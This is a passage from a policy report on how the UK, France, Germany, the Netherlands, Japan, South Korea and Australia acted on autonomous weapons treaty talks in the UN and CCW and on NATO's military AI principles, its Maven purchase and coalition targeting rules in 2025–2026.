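General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without changing what it buys or fields. Voting differently from the United States is also fairly routine. In 2025 Washington cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which 172 states backed in the committee, including all seven allies. It also cast the only vote against the annual report of the UN's Disarmament Commission. Its votes on AI were therefore part of a wider withdrawal from UN disarmament texts. An ally that voted the other way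 was one of more than 150 states doing so, and Washington would have had trouble punishing any of them for it.

This makes the allies' votes weaker evidence of courage, but they remain evidence of continuity. Abstaining on autonomous weapons or military AI would have been an easy way to follow Washington quietly, and none of the seven did so in December 2025.

Supporting the Austrian resolution also carries little risk because it asks for action in the CCW, where any party can block a treaty under the consensus rule. A government with doubts about negotiations could vote for them in New York and leave the United States or Russia to stop them in Geneva. Three weeks after the vote of 29 October 2026, American and Russian opposition had produced a watered-down agreement there, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). How hard the allies resisted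 that outcome is better evidence of their position than the 163 votes.

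## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2025–2026

The General Assembly keeps referring the issue of autonomous weapons back to the CCW because the convention's parties can make law on it. The 1980 convention is a framework for separate protocols, each regulating one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. It has five protocols, and Løvold points out that the newest, on explosive remnants of war, is from 2003. Any of the 128 parties can block a sixth protocol.

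From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties, drafted material for a possible sixth protocol. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging the kind of instrument. This let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as those that wanted voluntary guidelines. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising this "rolling text".

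### The statement of 42 states

On 5 September 2025, the last day of a week-long session, Brazil read out a statement in which 42 states said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the chair's text (Sharing4Good, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Delegates had spent part of the week arguing about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*, 2025). The 42 states evidently thought they could settle such questions in negotiations.

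*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, lists all 42 states that joined the statement. The group counts France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but its list contains 14 others: Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. Half of NATO's members had therefore declared themselves ready to negotiate. Three of the 42 states were only observers, so a little under a third of the parties (39 of 128) supported the statement.

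Montenegro and North Macedonia signed this statement but were not on the list at A Coruña five months later. Poland, Slovakia and the Baltic states were missing from both.

Of the seven allies this report examines, only France and Germany joined. The Netherlands probably stayed out because it was chairing the talks and a chair has to look neutral. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia also stayed out, though none of them was the chair.

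Britain's absence annoyed Article 36 most, because British officials had repeatedly called the CCW their preferred forum. In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement in New York that described the CCW as the "best opportunity to make progress" on these weapons. Article 36 thinks the real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject outside Geneva. Article 36 is a campaign group, but Britain's silence in September makes its interpretation more plausible.

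Britain was reluctant to support a treaty even before Washington changed course. In October 2024, when Biden was still president, members of parliament asked ministers whether they supported one. A defence minister cited the expert group's mandate and said Britain was working constructively to fulfil it.

### The last session of the expert group

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then, the number of governments ready to negotiate had grown. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 in August, including 66 of the convention's parties, or just over half of them.

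On the morning of Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the final report, in which he had already made some cuts. He removed one paragraph because some delegations objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that governments could return to the paragraph in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

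He then asked for first reactions, which appear in the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea was the most enthusiastic of the seven allies. It said it was generally ready to accept the text as it was and urged others to propose only truly critical changes. Australia and Japan were "broadly supportive" and asked delegations to concentrate on what consensus required. France could accept the text as it stood and noted that it was not a treaty. Britain was more guarded, saying that the draft was clearer and more concise but that it was still studying the text, which had to be legally and operationally sound. Germany did not speak before lunch.

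Belgium called the draft far from perfect but acceptable as a compromise, and warned against eroding it further. Switzerland said much the same.

The American delegate thought the draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulations and gave a robust basis for further talks. In his view, the remaining work was the technical task of stating the law accurately. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction that needed fine-tuning.

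By the next day the mood had changed. Two diplomatic sources told Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Two diplomats also said that the United States had formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. The report does not name the countries, so it is unclear whether any were allies. One of the diplomats saw the requests as a sign that Washington was seriously trying to reach consensus.

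The Pentagon was also revising its directive on autonomous weapons that week. American negotiators may have been wary of international wording that could constrain the new version.

The group adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, although the official date is the 4th. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version lost:

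- all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, or in other words whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will do, whether it works consistently, and whether anyone can find out afterwards why it struck a particular target;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to the design and development of the weapons, the stages at which engineers settle much of how they will behave;
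- references to international law in general, which gave way to international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight a war.

At least some of these changes came in the last two days. On the Thursday, Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias, but the final version does not mention reliability.

That deletion is strange because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the AI that US agencies adopt to be reliable. Washington apparently objected to making reliability an international expectation.

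Narrowing the text to humanitarian law leaves no obvious place for a warning that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war, because humanitarian law governs conduct in a war that has already begun. Other parts of international law govern whether a state may use force. The allies that supported such warnings in New York accepted a document in Geneva that mostly addresses other issues.

Human Rights Watch says the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. That wording is stronger than the A Coruña text, which mentions human judgment but not human control, and in Geneva the United States joined the consensus.

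### A definition that reaches beyond the weapon

The report also includes the first description of the weapons themselves that the parties have agreed on. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Because it requires loss of life, it is narrower than the Pentagon's definition, which covers selecting and engaging any target.

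It may be broader in another respect. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this confined the definition to parts the weapon cannot work without. A missile battery can use data from a military weather station, for example, but can fire without it, so the station would have fallen outside the definition. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a program elsewhere may validate it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire. Read literally, the new phrase could make all of these part of an autonomous weapon system and subject to the legal review that many states must give new weapons. In den Bosch told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

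The Geneva text matters to the allies because of the software they are buying. A program that feeds targets to a drone that then attacks by itself could count as part of the weapon, but one that feeds the same targets to an officer who approves each strike would not, because a person intervenes. The text therefore does not change the status of most decision-support software, including the kind that US forces used in Iran.

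### What the allies gave up in September

Because the group works by consensus, all seven allies accepted the deletions. Australia, Japan, South Korea and France had been willing to accept a stronger text two days earlier, but they agreed to the cuts to get an agreed report. Belgium, which had warned against weakening the text further, also accepted the cuts.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the result "positive news from Geneva", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. But *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who told the Washington Post that it had been "death by a thousand paper cuts". Human Rights Watch regretted the losses but judged the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, which 76 states now supported, 70 of them parties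 to the convention.

### The Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. Belgium, the only NATO member among them, told the General Assembly's First Committee that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would seriously weaken confidence in the CCW. Norway did not join the proposal but asked for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations.

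On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, the First Committee voted for negotiations.

Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations carried on informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's account, summarised in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline.

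Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording then weakened. He works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but his account is the most detailed of the closed-door sessions:

1. Schialer's plan was to negotiate a protocol.
2. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the main provisions in square brackets, the sign for disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
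3. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone knew what that term meant.
4. During the night the "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol" again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
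6. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Negotiators announced a deal under which the parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The deal keeps the date in Schialer's plan but drops almost everything that would have made the result a treaty. The instrument could still be a binding protocol, because the decision does not settle its legal status.

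Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but in his account of the last hours the objections came from Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Washington was known to prefer guidelines, and the treaty's supporters were making concessions to both countries. This does not establish whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 text on its own.

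A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters gave way because they were afraid of going home with nothing. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland were among those that softened their positions in the final hours.

### Where the seven allies stood

Stanciuc also cites a Politico report in which two anonymous EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea and Japan had resisted binding rules in November, along with the United States, Turkey and Israel. The sessions were closed, and EU officials may have wanted to shift some blame away from their own governments. Still, the account is consistent with what the same countries had done in public, particularly their absence from the 2025 statement.

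| Government | Statement of 42 states, September 2025 | First reaction to the chair's draft, September 2026 | Reported position, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Did not join | Still studying it | Resisted binding rules |
| France | Joined | Could live with it | A "hybrid document" |
| Germany | Joined | Did not speak | An "international instrument" |
| Netherlands | Did not join | Chaired the talks | Not named |
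| Japan | Did not join | Broadly supportive | Resisted binding rules |
| South Korea | Did not join | Ready to accept it | Resisted binding rules |
| Australia | Did not join | Broadly supportive | Not named |

France and Germany seem to have kept the same position throughout, wanting to negotiate but staying flexible about the legal form. In 2025 both declared themselves ready to negotiate "an instrument", but neither promised that it would be binding. In November 2026 France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. One of the drafts from the final night closely resembles the French idea, with both binding and non-binding provisions.

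A treaty's supporters are in a weaker position to insist on a "protocol" now that France and Germany, two of the largest European powers, have said they could do without one. Both governments may have seen the compromise as the only way to keep Washington involved, but Russia rejected it anyway.

The Netherlands' position is the hardest of the seven to determine. In den Bosch's drafts are poor evidence of what his government wanted, because his job was to find wording that 128 parties could accept. Berendsen's welcome for the September report shows that the Dutch valued consensus, as would be expected of the country responsible for producing it.

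Britain, Japan and South Korea were consistent in a different way, willing to help write down what the law already requires but much less willing to be bound by anything new. None of the three voted against the October resolution. They could have supported its call for "an instrument" and still resisted a binding protocol three weeks later without contradicting themselves. British voters may be keener on a treaty than their government is. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons.

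### Did Australia and South Korea obstruct a treaty?

Some critics count Australia and South Korea among the countries standing in the way. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*, a business newsletter, lists both with Russia, Israel, India and the United States and asserts that none of them wants binding obligations on systems it is developing. Its stated reason for the list is that these countries invest in autonomous weapons or are allied with countries that do. However, its examples of obstruction are Russian and American: repeated requests to clarify terms, delays over definitions, and proposals that weakened the chair's drafts.

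The transcript of 3 September 2026 suggests that neither South Korea nor Australia obstructed the talks, in the sense of blocking or diluting texts. South Korea was ready to accept a draft that still contained much of what Washington and Moscow later got removed, and Australia asked other delegations to limit their demands. A delegation can be agreeable in public and difficult in private, as the American one was, but no named source accuses South Korea or Australia of this in September.

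The weaker charge, that they do not want a treaty, is probably right about South Korea. It did not join the 42 states, and the EU diplomats named it among those who resisted binding rules in November. The evidence on Australia is thinner, because it also did not join the 42 states in 2025 but the diplomats did not name it. In 2023 it told the First Committee, according to a UN record, that it was committed to the expert group's substantive discussions and wanted them to continue, which either a supporter or an opponent of a treaty could have said. Australia has been cautious about a treaty, but the available evidence does not show that it has obstructed one.

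### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Within hours of the November outcome, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold, another campaigner, agreed. The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half full or half empty.

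The main argument for staying is that the CCW includes the countries whose weapons matter most. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would mostly bind governments that would be careful anyway. Washington and Moscow consented to the September report's definition and to the principle of human control and judgment, and a friendlier forum could not offer a text with that consent. Allied forces also plan to fight alongside American ones, and a treaty without the United States could leave their officers unsure which joint operations they could legally join.

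However, the CCW has produced no new protocol in 23 years, and its members were in their 13th year of discussing autonomous weapons when they agreed to continue until 2028. The veto also does damage before any country uses it. In both September and November, the majority gave up provisions it had supported in order to keep two countries in the talks. States accepted a mandate without a specified outcome, although Stop Killer Robots had said before the conference that they should reject any such mandate as a waste of resources.

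Moving negotiations outside the CCW has precedents. The treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) were both negotiated elsewhere after talks in the CCW had disappointed many governments. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia joined both, which shows that close US allies can accept a weapons ban that Washington rejects, although South Korea, another ally, joined neither.

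In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. Governments on NATO's eastern border would probably raise the same objection to a ban on autonomous weapons, and they would have a stronger case because both sides in the Ukraine war are developing such weapons.

If the CCW fails again in 2028, states could also take a middle course and bring a text on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly for a vote. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did this with their finished text in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it within days. But states would first need a finished text on autonomous weapons, and the CCW has not yet agreed even to negotiate one.

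*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports a count by Stop Killer Robots that has 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. A treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks could therefore draw wide support, but none of the seven allies reportedly pressed for a binding protocol at the Review Conference. Belgium and Norway would be more natural founders of an outside treaty, and France and Germany might follow if the text left room for non-binding parts. Britain, Japan and South Korea have the least reason to leave the Geneva talks, which suit governments that do not want to be bound because no binding rule can pass without Russian and American consent.

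## NATO: shared principles and American software

NATO decides by consensus, as the Geneva talks do, but in NATO the rule probably helps protect an existing text. In 2021 the allies, including the United States, agreed on six principles for military AI, and changing them would take the consent of all 32 current members. Since then the alliance has bought an American AI system for its headquarters and set out to adopt new technology much faster.

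### What the principles require

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The public summary lists six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principle of responsibility and accountability comes closest to a rule on human control. Under it, allies are to develop and use AI "with appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply" so that someone is accountable.

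NATO's phrase about judgment comes from American policy. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Directive 3000.09 has the similar "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NATO's phrase mentions neither humans nor force, so it leaves open who has to exercise the judgment and at what point. But unlike the directive, NATO's principles cover every type of AI application, including software that ranks targets for an officer, which most texts on autonomous weapons leave out.

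Under the principle of governability, allies must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. Someone must therefore be in a position to shut the system down, but nobody has to approve each strike.

The principles are also only a baseline. They "do not affect or supersede" existing national commitments, so allies with stricter rules keep them. Allies can also keep looser rules, as long as they can describe their level of judgment as appropriate.

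Neither the 2021 summary of NATO's AI strategy nor the July 2024 summary of the revised version warns that AI could start or widen a war. The 2021 text uses the word "escalate" once, to predict that AI will "escalate the speed of the threats we face", which is more an argument for adopting AI quickly than for caution. The 2024 summary calls safety concerns "significant, particularly for military use" and discusses disinformation at some length. NATO therefore had no public warnings about escalation to drop when Washington changed course. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the alliance had released only a summary, so the unpublished text may contain such warnings.

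### More emphasis on adoption since 2024

In the 2024 revision, NATO restated the six principles by name and called for more testing of AI systems, but did not repeat the phrase about judgment. It also pushed harder for adoption and called it vital to use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible", where applicable. One of its goals was greater interoperability "between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", so that different countries' forces could exchange data and work together. Biden was still president, so NATO's interest in speed did not begin with the current US administration.

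Neither strategy seems to have changed since. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a page updated on 30 November 2026, presents both as current policy, and its timeline shows no later amendment. The emphasis may have shifted a little, because the page lists faster adoption first, while both strategies put it second among their four aims, after responsible use. The page's order could also be a web editor's choice.

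The principles' effect on what NATO does is harder to judge. NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put them into practice (NATO 2022). The board first met in February 2023 to start work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's timeline includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal, but not the completion of the standard.

### Maven

NATO's most important AI purchase so far is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. The US military also uses it. NATO and Palantir finalised the deal on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement by NCIA, the alliance's communications agency.

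A military headquarters receives satellite images, radar data, intelligence reports and other information, often through systems that cannot exchange data. Maven combines this information in a single picture of the battlefield and uses AI, including large language models, to help officers follow events, plan operations and find targets. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO's largest exercises, calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system. Maven is decision-support software, so the principles apply to it but rules on autonomous weapons mostly do not.

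NATO bought Palantir's Maven system six months after outlining the requirement. *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes an analyst who called that pace "insane by defence standards", because military software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, by which time it is typically out of date. NATO saved time by not holding a competition. In Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, a representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, says the software was already "active and proven" in nine member countries.

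Six months before the purchase, in late September 2024, Trump had not yet been elected to a second term, and Hegseth's acceleration memorandum was more than 15 months away. The purchase shows that NATO was willing to rely on American software, but it can't have begun as a response to the new policy.

NATO first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025. In August, more than 100 people trained on it at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway before a larger exercise, which the colonel in charge of the project at SHAPE considered its first real test. Developers from Palantir, Maven's vendor, helped staff prepare scenarios for that exercise. Vendors often help test their own new software, but this is a poor substitute for an independent trial.

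By March 2026 NATO was installing Maven in all its operational headquarters. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of them, told Rozouvan that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (*NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). He wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints. Three months later NATO declared that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). The software evidently worked by then, but officers may not have learned when to distrust it.

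In its 2021 strategy, NATO promised to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. The communications agency expected staff to start using Maven within 30 days, but its announcement of the purchase mentions neither an assessment nor the six principles. NATO may have done the assessment privately, but outsiders cannot check whether the purchase, one of the quickest in NATO's history, met the alliance's own conditions.

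### The adoption plan and the Ankara summit

NATO leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague in June 2025. The plan sets a 24-month limit for adopting new technological products and integrating them into allied forces. It also offers allies shared objectives and best practices to "improve adoption procedures, commit resources and accept risk".

The last phrase resembles Hegseth's later argument that slowness is more dangerous than imperfect systems. But NATO's description of the plan is mostly about procurement, and the risk seems to be largely spending money on products that fail. NATO also wants common approval standards, so that armies can trust a new product sooner. The plan grew out of a July 2024 NATO report, before the change in Washington.

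NATO held its next summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a month after Trump's memorandum on AI. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* contains one sentence on AI: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." The cloud would presumably let national forces store and process data together. The declaration does not name the standards that would make the cloud interoperable or the companies that would supply the models, and it does not mention responsible use or human control.

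*NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, interprets this as a pledge to make drones, the cloud and AI models interoperable. The declaration applies the word "interoperable" only to the cloud. But a shared cloud would be of little use if national systems could not connect to it, so the plan will probably lead to the wider interoperability the commentary describes.

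The declaration's silence on responsible use is weak evidence that allies have abandoned it. It has only six short paragraphs. According to *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, the European allies' main unspoken aims were to avoid a public argument with the United States and to show unity. Trump had just renewed his threat to take control of Greenland. A paragraph on restraint in military AI would have been easy to leave out.

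Leaders in Ankara also agreed to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years. These investments may test the principles sooner than the cloud does. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 24 seconds, and a person who has to approve each shot against a large group will soon fall behind. Allies are therefore likely to feel the most pressure to let machines fire under supervision when defending against drones.

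### How software carries policy

Officers can apply a written rule to the case at hand, but targeting software comes with many of the choices already made. These include how high the software's confidence score must be before it presents a vehicle as a target, what information an officer sees with the target, whether officers approve targets one at a time or in batches, and what records the system keeps. If an American company makes these choices for the Pentagon and an ally uses the product unchanged, the ally's officers will be working partly under American policy, whatever their own government has promised.

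A common cloud would increase this effect. The ECFR commentary illustrates the change with Link 16, the network NATO forces currently use to share data. When a radar receives an echo, the national system it belongs to decides whether the echo is a real object, such as an aircraft. The system shares only the result and discards echoes it cannot identify. Link 16 dates from a time when computers could not handle the raw data. Newer systems, such as Ukraine's Delta, collect raw data from many sensors and can find targets that no single radar would detect.

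This is a military advantage, but it also changes where the first judgment about a target happens. Under Link 16, a Dutch frigate's own system classifies what its radar detects, whereas in a shared cloud, common software could do this for all the allies. Whoever maintains that software would influence what they all treat as a target.

ECFR's main example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating and integrating drones. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages updates and distribution. Developers at two European drone manufacturers told ECFR that they cannot see substantial parts of the code. An army therefore could not fully verify what the software does on its drones. American arms-export rules also cover parts of the software, so Washington could have a say in where European companies sell drones built around it.

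These export rules have already affected how allies' weapons are used in war. When Britain and France supplied Ukraine with their Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, Ukraine initially could not fire them at targets inside Russia. The mission-planning software and data fell under the rules, so Washington had to approve. American policy was more cautious than that of Britain and France. Dependence on American software can therefore impose restraint on an ally or remove it, without giving the ally a choice.

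European officials worry most about a sudden loss of service. In October 2026 Ukraine reported new restrictions on Starshield, the military satellite service run by the American company SpaceX. Terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered the drones that Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attacks. US officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because Trump had recently demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries.

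Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Europe, told Gray within days that Maven was different. "There are no kill switches," he said, and neither the company nor the US government could turn the system off. Customers could also run it without Palantir's staff. This assurance comes from the vendor, but it is specific. Software on a customer's own computers is also harder to cut off than a satellite link. The assurance does not resolve the question about policy, however. A NATO headquarters could fully control whether Maven runs and still depend on Palantir for updates, new AI models and an explanation of why the system ranked one target above another.

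### One target, two rules

The problem is clearest when two allies with different rules use the same kill chain. In a hypothetical case, Ally A and Ally B are defending a stretch of front together on a shared network. Ally A requires an officer to approve every strike. Ally B allows supervised autonomy, in which a commander approves an area, a time period and a type of target in advance. B's weapons may then attack any target that fits those limits, while an operator watches and can call off the attack.

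1. **Detection.** A drone belonging to A films a truck under some trees and sends the video to the network.
2. **Identification.** Shared software compares the video with radar and intelligence data and labels the truck a mobile rocket launcher, with 90 per cent confidence. Whoever configured the software set 85 per cent as the level at which a vehicle becomes a target.
3. **Assignment.** The software looks for a weapon that can hit the truck before it moves. A has artillery in range, but its officers usually need three minutes to approve a strike. B has a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, which could hit the truck in 40 seconds. The software picks B's weapon.
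4. **Engagement.** The truck is inside B's approved area. B's operator gets a notice and has 20 seconds to intervene, sees no reason to, and the munition strikes.
5. **Assessment.** A's drone films the wreck. The truck was carrying irrigation pipes.

Formally, B's rule governed the strike, because each country's rules apply to its own forces and B's weapon did the damage. A's rule did not apply, even though the strike depended on A's drone and none of A's officers approved it. If B took the legally required precautions, the strike may have been lawful despite the mistake. A would then have a political complaint against B, but perhaps not a legal one.

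In practice, the third step determined the outcome. Software that favours the fastest available weapon will tend to send targets to whichever ally has the least demanding approval procedure. Over hundreds of targets, B's rule would become the coalition's usual rule without any government agreeing to it. A could keep its three-minute procedure and promote it in Geneva, but its artillery would sit idle.

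NATO's principles do not resolve this. Both allies can claim to have used appropriate judgment, B's operator could have stopped the munition, and the principles do not change national commitments. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) identifies three parties that could plausibly be responsible: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. Nobody has decided in advance which of them would be responsible.

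Oktenli also sees a risk of escalation inside an alliance, where a strike under one member's permissive rule could commit the others to consequences they never authorised. If the truck had been a real launcher on Russian soil, for instance, Russia might have held A and B equally responsible. This risk differs from the usual fear that one enemy will mistake another's automated response for an attack.

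NATO has handled differences between national rules before. In its air campaigns over Kosovo and Libya, national representatives could keep their own country's aircraft out of strikes they objected to. But that takes time, and representatives can only object to strikes they are told about. Oktenli argues that leaving the decision to a coalition commander would not solve the problem, because distributed kill chains are meant to run faster than a commander can. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, the commander makes a decision at each phase, and autonomous engagement would move faster than that process.

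The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions offers a partial legal model. Its members may fight alongside countries that use the weapon, but members may not expressly request its use when they alone control the choice of munition. A similar rule would let A share data with B but forbid A to request an autonomous strike. In the example, though, the software assigned the weapon, so A requested nothing.

Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold in machine-readable form. The shared system would apply the strictest threshold by default and record which one it used, and allies would practise handling disagreements in their exercises. The record and the exercises seem worthwhile because they would cost little and would show governments where their rules conflict before anyone is killed.

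Defaulting to the strictest rule is harder to accept. A single cautious member could slow the whole network, including defences against incoming drones, where three minutes is far too long. A country under attack would be tempted to take its weapons off the network, and the cautious ally would then lose what influence it had. A narrower version might work better, in which A requires a person to approve any offensive strike that uses video from its drones, and defensive fire follows a separate rule that the allies have agreed in advance.

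This problem is still some way off, and Oktenli says it is not yet a crisis. He may also overestimate how well allied systems already work together, since ECFR describes European forces as badly fragmented, with different services in the same country often running different command systems. Maven passes its results to officers, who decide what to do with them, but a milder version of the problem can still arise. An officer from country A could personally approve a strike, as A's rule requires, using a target list that another country's analysts produced to a lower standard.

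### The European assumption

ICDS (2026) makes the broadest argument that American policy has undermined NATO's arrangements. Its brief of 24 November says that allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to agree on principles for responsible military AI, largely under American leadership. Europeans assumed that US policy would stay within that consensus and that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with it. Then the second Trump administration "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". ICDS cites the president's memorandum and the Pentagon's strategy, and contrasts the American emphasis on speed with a European concern for safe, transparent and accountable use.

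NATO borrowed American wording for its principles, so a European defence ministry could reasonably assume that a system meeting the Pentagon's rules would roughly meet NATO's. It therefore had less reason to write its own tests or insist on seeing the code. If the Pentagon loosens its rules, the ministry may have no other safeguard.

ICDS's argument is stronger on policy than on products. Washington has not withdrawn from the principles, and the June memorandum still requires AI that is reliable and controllable. ICDS does not show that any particular American system used by allies has stopped complying. The Geneva talks give a better reason for doubt, because reliability, explainability and traceability, which all appear in the names of NATO's principles, were dropped from the experts' report in September 2026 after the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes. The United States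 may accept these commitments among allies but not worldwide. Even so, a European official could fairly ask how firmly it still holds them.

ICDS recommends that European allies speed up the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI and develop the ability to use it without the United States, including advanced models of their own. In its earlier piece on Ankara, it argued that Europeans must be able to act through NATO without American interference or a veto. Maven complicates that plan because it is American software, and the headquarters that would run such an operation now use it.

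### The case for keeping pace

Others think Europe's greater danger is falling behind. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in Washington in September 2026 that allies "don't have the resources that we do" and lack the Pentagon's experience and scale. He was speaking of NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He said his office was helping them avoid mistakes the Pentagon had made.

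The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) points out that Stanley's remark is in effect a case for buying American, whether or not it was meant that way. Allies that learn military AI from the Pentagon are likely to adopt its suppliers and technical choices. Stanley is clearly right about money. The Pentagon committed about $800 million to contracts with four AI companies, and no European ministry has a comparable budget for AI. The article's counterexample is Ukraine, which has achieved a great deal with cheap autonomous systems that it improves every few weeks.

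The argument from interoperability does not depend on Stanley's motives. American forces will plan and fight with AI whatever their allies do. If an allied headquarters needs a day to produce a target list that an American one produces in an hour, that ally will either delay joint operations or have little part in them. It may have more influence over how the alliance uses AI if its officers take part and understand the system. European replacements would also take time. According to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, some government and military officials say that Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale and operational experience. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who has an obvious commercial interest, has accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology (Oren, 2026, *Palantir's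 clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*).

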